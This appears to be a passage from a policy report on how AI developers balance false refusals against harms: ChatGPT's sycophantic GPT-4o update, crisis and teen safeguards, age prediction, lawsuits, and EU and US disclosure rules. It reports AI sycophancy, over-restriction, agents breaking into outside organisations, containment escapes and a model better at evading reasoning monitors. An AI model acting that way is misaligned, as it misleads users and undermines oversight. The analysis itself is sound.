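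OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts on Astra. It said in August that it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.

Rivals' releases also affect Anthropic's settings without any special clause. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow more of the rest. It also scores a jailbreak's severity relative to the tools that attackers already have. Both rules make sense, because there is little point in withholding from defenders what any attacker can get elsewhere. They also mean that each time a rival releases a stronger model, some blocked requests become allowed and the same jailbreak receives a lower score. A company that wanted looser safeguards would have an incentive to overestimate what its rivals' models can do, so the comparison needs published tests.

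The events of August are some evidence that AI developers can pause despite competition. Days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI paused some of its work anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, who thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Competition for staff can therefore make a developer more cautious, even when competition for customers discourages caution.

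The pause was short, however, and OpenAI never stopped all development. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not adding a fixed delay. Under her approach, the standard has to be set first, because otherwise a company under pressure can decide that whatever time it has taken was enough.

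OpenAI proposed a shared standard in November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition brings progress and choice and protects against concentrated power, but they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If all leading developers had to meet the same conditions before release, none could cite a less careful rival as a reason to loosen its safeguards. Until then, a company that loosens a safeguard because of a competitor could publish the comparison it relied on, including which requests it would still block if the competitor's model did not exist.

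## ChatGPT, distressed users and teenagers: different settings for different people

Anthropic's safeguards on Fable mostly protect other people from the user. A developer also has to decide how cautious a model should be when the user is the one at risk, such as someone in a mental-health crisis or a 13-year-old. OpenAI has repeatedly changed how ChatGPT handles such users since April 2025, and it now has one setting for adults and another for teenagers.

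### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how the company decided to release the update. Scores on its standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI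 had no pre-release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the good scores over the testers' impressions, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI gave the A/B test too much weight. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people approve of, so users' approval in the test was partly a result of the fault, while the testers' unease did not depend on those ratings.

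OpenAI had compared two versions of the model without scoring them for sycophancy, the attribute on which they differed most. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had a whole section against sycophancy.

Before this episode, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to let behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch too, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. This gives testers' doubts a formal role, but doesn't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, before OpenAI withholds an update that users prefer.

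### Responding to people in crisis

In September 2025, OpenAI began to treat emotional conversations more cautiously. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By the end of the month, the company was testing a system that could switch models for a single message. Some users reacted angrily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

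This resembles Fable's fallback, except that OpenAI considered the substitute model better suited to the conversation. A user who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could still feel worse off. Making users ask which model is answering also protects them less than Fable's automatic notice does.

On October 14, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the users' complaint in a post on X. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now dealt with the serious risks and could relax the restrictions in most cases. OpenAI had updated the default model on October 3 but did not publish its measurements until October 27, so outsiders could not check his claim for nearly two weeks.

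More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the update by writing model answers, rating responses and advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
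|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

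The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the update helped, because the other two measures are based on OpenAI's own definitions of good behaviour. The clinicians found smaller improvements, but they were comparing the update with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people each rejected half the answers at random.

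These reductions are all relative, and OpenAI did not say how often ChatGPT gave bad answers in real use. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had been getting at least one bad answer a week, and their number fell by the same 65%, the update would have cut it from 120,000 to 42,000. If the starting rate was 1%, the number would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200. Whether the remaining risk was low enough to justify relaxing other restrictions depends on which starting rate is closer to the truth.

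OpenAI also published no rate for the opposite error, in which ChatGPT treats an ordinary conversation as a crisis. It acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. Because real cases are rare, false positives can outnumber them. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would flag 450 messages correctly and about 5,000 incorrectly, so about one flag in twelve would be right.

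That may be good enough for switching to a more careful model, which does little harm if the user was only discussing a novel, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police. The right threshold depends on what OpenAI does after a flag, so a product that can switch models, show a hotline number and alert a parent needs a separate threshold for each.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help the model recognise a risk of suicide or violence that builds up over a conversation. It checked their effect on ordinary users and reported that people showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them. User preference is a reasonable way to find out whether a safeguard makes ordinary conversations worse, though it had been a poor guide to whether GPT-4o was safe.

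### Why adults and teenagers get different settings

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". One response is segmentation, which gives different groups different deployment points. For example, the invented safeguard settings A and B break even when a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false positive. If a miss is 2,000 times as bad when the user is an adult and 10,000 times as bad when the user is a child, the looser A is right for adults and the stricter B is right for children, so either setting alone would be wrong for one group.

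On September 16, 2025, Altman explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* why OpenAI was separating teenagers from adults. He wrote that the three principles in the title conflict, and that for teenagers OpenAI puts safety ahead of freedom and privacy. Adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". ChatGPT should agree if an adult asks for flirtatious conversation or for help with a short story that depicts a suicide, but it should refuse both to a teenager. If a teenager is having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

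The stricter setting also has drawbacks for teenagers. A 16-year-old may have a good reason to write a story about a friend's suicide. Alerting a parent, even about a real crisis, can be dangerous if the parent is part of the problem.

### Guessing who is a child

OpenAI can apply different rules only if it knows which users are under 18. Some teenagers give a false age, so in January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model bases its prediction on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. The model can wrongly place an adult in the teen experience or leave a minor in the adult one.

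The threshold rule also applies here, with *p* as the probability that the user is a minor. If leaving a minor unprotected is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, OpenAI should apply the teen rules whenever *p* is above 10%. Altman promised that OpenAI would default to the under-18 experience when in doubt, and the January announcement repeated this for cases where OpenAI is not confident or has incomplete information. Neither statement gives the probability at which OpenAI would apply the teen rules.

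They don't give error rates either. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults and that ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18. If ChatGPT relied on age prediction for all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. The real figure should be lower because many teenagers give their true age.

No comparable figure is available for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system tagged some adults as teenagers, and that they worried about the privacy of proving their age. To do so, they can send a live selfie or, in some countries, a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. Altman had called ID checks a privacy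 compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff". Someone who objects to OpenAI guessing their age from their behaviour faces an uncomfortable choice, because the way to stop it is to verify their age with Persona.

An invented example shows how OpenAI could justify a threshold if it published both error rates. Take 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors. Suppose a lower threshold would reduce the share of minors missed from 12% to 6% but raise the share of adults misclassified as minors from 2% to 4%. The change would protect 6 more minors and restrict 18 more adults. OpenAI should make it if leaving one minor unprotected is worse than restricting three adults, most of whom could undo the mistake with a selfie. Many people would agree to that, but they might not if protecting the same 6 minors meant restricting 180 adults.

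OpenAI also has a financial interest in the threshold. It doesn't show advertisements in accounts that it predicts belong to minors, so a lower threshold would reduce its advertising revenue. This is another reason for outsiders to want to know what the threshold is.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested whether the system would detect a child using an adult account. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, some of which stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT repeated that age correctly in its answers, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen experience or asked for proof of age.

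A handful of accounts cannot establish an error rate, and the system might have reacted given more time. But if OpenAI really defaults to the safer experience when information is incomplete, a new account whose owner says they are 13 should clearly get it.

### Testing the teenage version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a set of study tools, content limits, break reminders and alerts to parents, which OpenAI switches on automatically for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had been testing the existing teen accounts since July, so it repeated its prompts after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

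| ChatGPT's answers to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could be chance because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, since the share of answers to depression prompts that named a hotline went from 63% to 3%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen features may not have caused the difference.

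The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT included one in its responses to 27 of them. Moving a single threshold for all referrals would help one of these groups but make things worse for the other, so ChatGPT has to get better at telling the cases apart.

The alerts to parents failed more clearly. Testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that a parent's account must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains only some of the failures, because some accounts had been linked for longer. An account with weeks of crisis-related messages did produce two alerts, each within an hour. Common Sense Media inferred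 that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a single conversation.

OpenAI has good reason to set a high threshold for alerts, because a sensitive detector would produce many false alarms and an alert can damage a teenager's trust in the product or make them less safe at home. But parents can't judge whether the absence of an alert is reassuring without knowing how often the system misses a real crisis. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI for that figure on launch day. They also asked how quickly alerts arrive, how many families have linked accounts, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age.

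Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. Its test results are more mixed than the rating. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt, and the clinicians considered much of what it said about mental health sound. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney, who leads the organisation's AI programmes, said that the new version didn't behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of knowing this. That is a strong objection to how OpenAI presented the product, but it does not establish that a teenager would be better off without it, because the tests did not measure what teenagers would do instead or how much they gain from using it to study.

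### The adult setting that did not arrive

Giving different users different settings was also supposed to make ChatGPT less restrictive for adults. In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, which many participants in OpenAI's public consultation had favoured. When criticised, he said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Jenny Kim, a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), accused the company of using people "like guinea pigs" and asked how it would keep children out.

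OpenAI presented the plan to its advisory council on wellbeing and AI in January 2026, and The Decoder reports that the council unanimously objected. Its members expected minors to get around the age check and thought erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Better age prediction would address only the first concern, since adults can become dependent too. OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

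It then delayed the launch twice and shelved the feature indefinitely in March after opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, the Brazilian outlet Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the feature still had no launch date.

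It was reasonable for OpenAI to wait while its age check was misclassifying 12% of minors as adults. But the delay leaves adults without the lawful fiction they wanted, and OpenAI has not told them what error rate it would accept. Stating one would let them tell whether OpenAI is postponing access or refusing it.

### Lawsuits over too little caution

The courts may also influence ChatGPT's settings. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) counts seven suits in 2025 that accused OpenAI of psychological harm. Dozens of private suits had followed by October 2026. State governments became involved more gradually. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for better safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026).

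On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges negligence, deceptive trade practices and breaches of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, and seeks civil penalties and limits on the data OpenAI collects from children under 13. Later that month, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of states led by New York and California, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

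On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to commit suicide. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants industry-wide rules.

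Such cases can change a product before any judge rules on them. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

None of these governments is suing because ChatGPT refuses too much. A novelist who loses an afternoon to needless refusals, or an adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a child, rarely loses enough to justify a lawsuit. Litigation therefore makes OpenAI more cautious, while its wish to keep subscribers and show advertisements makes it less so. Neither pressure is a good measure of how users would weigh too much caution against too little.

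### A ranking is not an exchange rate

In his September post, Altman explained OpenAI's choices more openly than most companies do. He named the values in conflict, said which came first for teenagers, gave examples that many readers would dislike, and accepted that not everyone would agree. A parent who thinks ChatGPT should never help an adult write about suicide can therefore see which decision to dispute.

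But the ranking does not determine the settings. If teen safety always came before privacy, OpenAI would demand an ID from every user, because that would catch more minors than guessing age from behaviour. It asks for ID only in some cases and countries. It also lets teenagers use ChatGPT, although banning them would eliminate the risk that the product gives a teenager bad advice. Both choices are defensible, since checking the IDs of a billion people would be a serious intrusion and teenagers benefit from help with their studies. They also show that OpenAI gives up some teen safety for privacy and access, and it has not stated how much it is willing to give up.

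OpenAI has published some of the likely effects of its choices, including the October 2025 estimates and, since August 2026, tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from teenagers. In its September 2025 and January 2026 posts on teenagers, it does not compare the alternatives it considered, such as a stricter setting for everyone or ID checks for all new accounts. It also does not say how many adults it expected to misclassify.

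That gap affects both groups of critics. People who find ChatGPT too restrictive have mostly anecdotes, because only OpenAI can count how many harmless conversations it interrupts. People who find it too permissive have better evidence, but it comes from prompts that testers wrote to be difficult. Testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, obtained dangerous advice while posing as teenagers. The center's Imran Ahmed complained to FOX 29 that "this AI keeps saying yes" (*ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*). Such tests prove that a failure can happen but don't measure how often it does. OpenAI could answer both groups by having outside reviewers check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with users' consent, and publishing the rate of each type of error separately for adults and teenagers.

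## What the law asks developers to write down

OpenAI has largely decided for itself which of ChatGPT's error rates to publish. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now require AI developers to write down part of their reasoning about risk, although much of it goes only to officials. To check a developer's choice of how cautious to make a model, a reader would want such a document to state which options the developer rejected, what rate it used to trade one kind of error against another, how many false positives there were, who made the decision, and what would reopen it.

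### The AI Act's trade-off clause

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to prepare technical documentation for the authorities before selling the system. The required contents, listed in the European Commission's online copy of *Annex IV*, include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight, among other things.

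The same item on the list covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, the system's optimisation goals, and how much its parameters matter. On a broad reading, a provider would have to disclose a scoring formula like GPT-5's training reward, along with its weights, which would be close to an exchange rate. But the provider doesn't have to describe the designs it rejected, and it could probably satisfy the trade-off clause by saying in one sentence that it gave up a little accuracy for more robustness.

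Annex IV also requires accuracy figures, including figures for particular groups of people, but it does not require the provider to count the two kinds of error separately. If 10 of every million requests are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing misses all 10 but is still 99.999% accurate.

The people responsible for testing must sign and date their reports. Nobody has to sign the trade-off decision itself.

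None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force six days earlier. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope reports a date of August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in other products. Once the rules apply, the duty will cover a company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model such as Claude, but it will not cover the model itself merely because it is powerful.

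### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act leaves unclear what this means in practice. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

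A developer that signs must first write a framework. The chapter lists four risks that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then explains which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

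The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release, which makes it a little harder to fit the criteria to a finished model. The developer still chooses the criteria. It may estimate a risk as a probability and an amount of damage in euros, or just call the risk "moderate".

Under the code, the developer must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria, to allow for mistakes in its own assessment. Testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, the model may improve after the tests, or attackers may get around the safeguards. This differs from the safety margin around Fable 5, which was a band of harmless requests that Anthropic blocked.

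Suppose a developer decides that any model able to solve half the tasks in a hacking test needs stronger protection. If the developer thinks better prompting could add 10 percentage points to the score and later upgrades could add another 5, it should introduce that protection once a model scores 35%. The code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum.

A developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code therefore limits harm, as Safe RLHF does in training, but unlike Safe RLHF it doesn't require answers to be as helpful as possible within that limit. Anthropic's prototype classifier, which refused 44% of traffic, could pass this test at least as easily as its production-grade successor.

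### The reasons for release

By the time a model goes on sale, its developer must give a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the part on its reasons for release, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it.

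The list of conditions that would undermine the developer's case is the most useful of these for anyone checking the decision later. OpenAI's August and September posts on Astra gave no such list, but the code requires developers to give one to the AI Office in advance.

The rest of the report contains much of the evidence, including all the test results relevant to systemic risk, at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. That comparison shows how much the chosen safeguards achieve, but not what a slightly stricter or looser version would have achieved. The developer must also describe the limitations of its safeguards. It could mention false positives there, but the code's example is training that makes bad behaviour harder to detect later.

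The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It may allow a developer acting in good faith to send the report up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version with its reasons for release without delay. The developer publishes a summary for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercial secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. The summary can describe risks and safeguards at a high level, so outsiders may never see the safety margins or the conditions that would reopen the decision.

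Developers must update the report when they have reason to believe something has seriously undermined their justification, such as a major incident, a new capability or one of the conditions they listed. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed.

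This trigger applies only to changes that could weaken the case that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 could have weakened that case, and so could have required an update first. When Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier in July, it flagged more harmless coding requests, but the case only became stronger. A developer could therefore double its false positives without triggering an update on this ground.

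A decision not to release a model leaves even less of a record. OpenAI did not have to write a Model Report when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because that duty arises when a developer puts a model on the market. The code does require signatories to keep track of "key decisions" about risk and to show them to the AI Office on request.

It is also fairly strict about who is responsible for what. To be sure of meeting the standard, a company should assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. But the report does not have to name the person who approved a release.

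The code's introductory principles encourage developers to find ways of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". But no commitment in the chapter requires them to measure how much they have reduced those capabilities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small team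 to check several companies' largest systems.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

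The first enforcement test concerns containment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. If they are right, the EU's rules would mostly apply to the decision to release a model and not to the risks a developer takes before release.

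In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that the Office had asked both companies about every case in which a model escaped containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That question is directly relevant to GPT-6 Astra, which is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors rely on. None of the reported questions was about harmless requests that a safeguard blocked.

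Uuk also describes an open letter from three campaign groups and several researchers, who want the Commission not only to request information but also to run evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market where necessary. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A Model Report can cover every question in the code and still be wrong, so the Office needs enough staff and access to repeat some of the tests.

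### California, New York and a voluntary standard

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). They must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks with each new frontier model.

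Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | The full framework and Model Report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
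| SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Assessments of risk from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety framework | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion €600 million, so the American penalties deter companies less than the embarrassment of being caught. SB 53 does let California's attorney general seek a penalty when a company breaks its own published framework, but this gives the company a reason to write the framework vaguely. The state could enforce a promise to keep wrongful refusals below one in a thousand, but not a promise to balance safety and usefulness.

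SB 53 also covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's choice of a threshold for ChatGPT's age check falls well outside that definition, as does most fraud.

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses trade-offs more directly. It says that qualities such as accuracy, privacy and interpretability can conflict, and advises organisations to resolve these conflicts openly and give reasons that suit the setting. It recommends documenting a system's expected benefits and the harm its errors could cause, financial or otherwise. It mentions false-positive and false-negative rates as measures of accuracy.

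NIST deliberately does not say how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A company could follow the guide closely and still choose almost any deployment point, but it would have written down something about both sides of the choice. Nobody checks whether a company has written this down.

### How developers have responded

Most of the relevant developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU code, according to the European Commission. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act but has to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

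Developers have also published their own frameworks, including Anthropic's for California's law in December 2025 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Such frameworks set out a company's general approach before a particular model is ready, so even a good one cannot explain why the company chose one classifier threshold over another.

The most informative figures on the downsides of caution have come from other documents. Anthropic published Fable 5's fallback rate and the refusal rates of its classifiers, although none of the laws in the table above required it to. A developer that volunteers such figures can choose which ones to release, measure them against a convenient baseline, or stop publishing them when they get worse.

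### Five questions for each text

| Text | Rejected options? | Exchange rate? | False positives? | Decision maker? | What would reopen the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | No, only the trade-off decisions | No, but design goals and parameters come close | Not separately from accuracy | Signatures on test reports | A monitoring plan, but no list of conditions |
| EU code of practice | No | No | No | Process and responsibilities, but no name | Yes |
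| SB 53 | No | No | No | Internal governance, but no name | Triggers for revising the framework |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | Internal governance, but no name | Framework reviews |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Alternatives that don't use AI | No | Suggested | Roles and executive responsibility | Regular review |

The code covers the last question best, and developers give their answers mainly to the AI Office. None of the texts requires developers to state an exchange rate. The three that apply to general-purpose models, by law or by commitment, also don't cover false positives.

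### Asking about risk but not about caution

There is a good case for this imbalance. A company already has a commercial reason to care about needless refusals, because customers who dislike them can leave. Someone harmed by a criminal who used the model has no such influence, so the law has to make the company consider that person. An office with a few dozen evaluators also has more important work than counting refused homework questions. And a developer that had to report the downsides of caution might exaggerate them to justify weaker safeguards.

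But developers consider how many harmless requests a model will refuse, whether or not they report it. In the invented example, setting A misses one harmful request per million and blocks 500 harmless ones, while setting B misses 0.1 and blocks 5,000. A developer that wants to avoid the extra refusals can define one miss per million as an acceptable risk and release A. In its report, the developer would justify that limit and show that the model met it. It would not have to mention B, or the 4,500 additional harmless requests B would block, which probably influenced its choice of limit. Officials would then judge whether A is safe enough without knowing that a setting ten times safer was available, or how many more harmless requests it would have blocked.

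The opposite mistake is just as hard to see. Anthropic's two-stage cascade did at least as well as its exchange classifier on every measure and needed far less computing. If both kept risk below the limit, a developer could comply with the code using either one. Choosing the exchange classifier would make the service more expensive for users with no benefit, and the AI Office would find no reason to object in the Model Report.

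Customers' ability to leave also protects some users better than others. Someone who wants help with an email can switch to a competitor within minutes, but a virologist may find that every leading model blocks the same questions, partly because their developers all face the same rules about biological risk. There are also too few virologists for their lost subscriptions to matter much to any of these companies.

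The gap affects regulators' decisions too. After US export controls led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic got it back on sale by accepting more false positives, and neither side published an estimate of their effect on users. The AI Office can now order a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the EU market. To judge whether such an order is proportionate, it would need to know how many legitimate uses the order would block.

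The AI Office may not need a new law to find out how a developer chose a classifier's threshold. Signatories to the code have to keep track of their key decisions about reducing risk, and the choice of threshold is arguably one of them. The Office could ask a developer which thresholds it tested, how many harmless requests each one blocked, and why it chose the one it did.

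## What a checkable record would contain

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to wait a full second before braking so that the car would not brake hard for hazards that did not exist. Uber had accepted slower reactions to real emergencies in return for fewer false alarms, much as an AI developer does when it loosens a classifier's threshold. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, found that Uber lacked proper ways to assess the risks of its choices.

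### One second without braking

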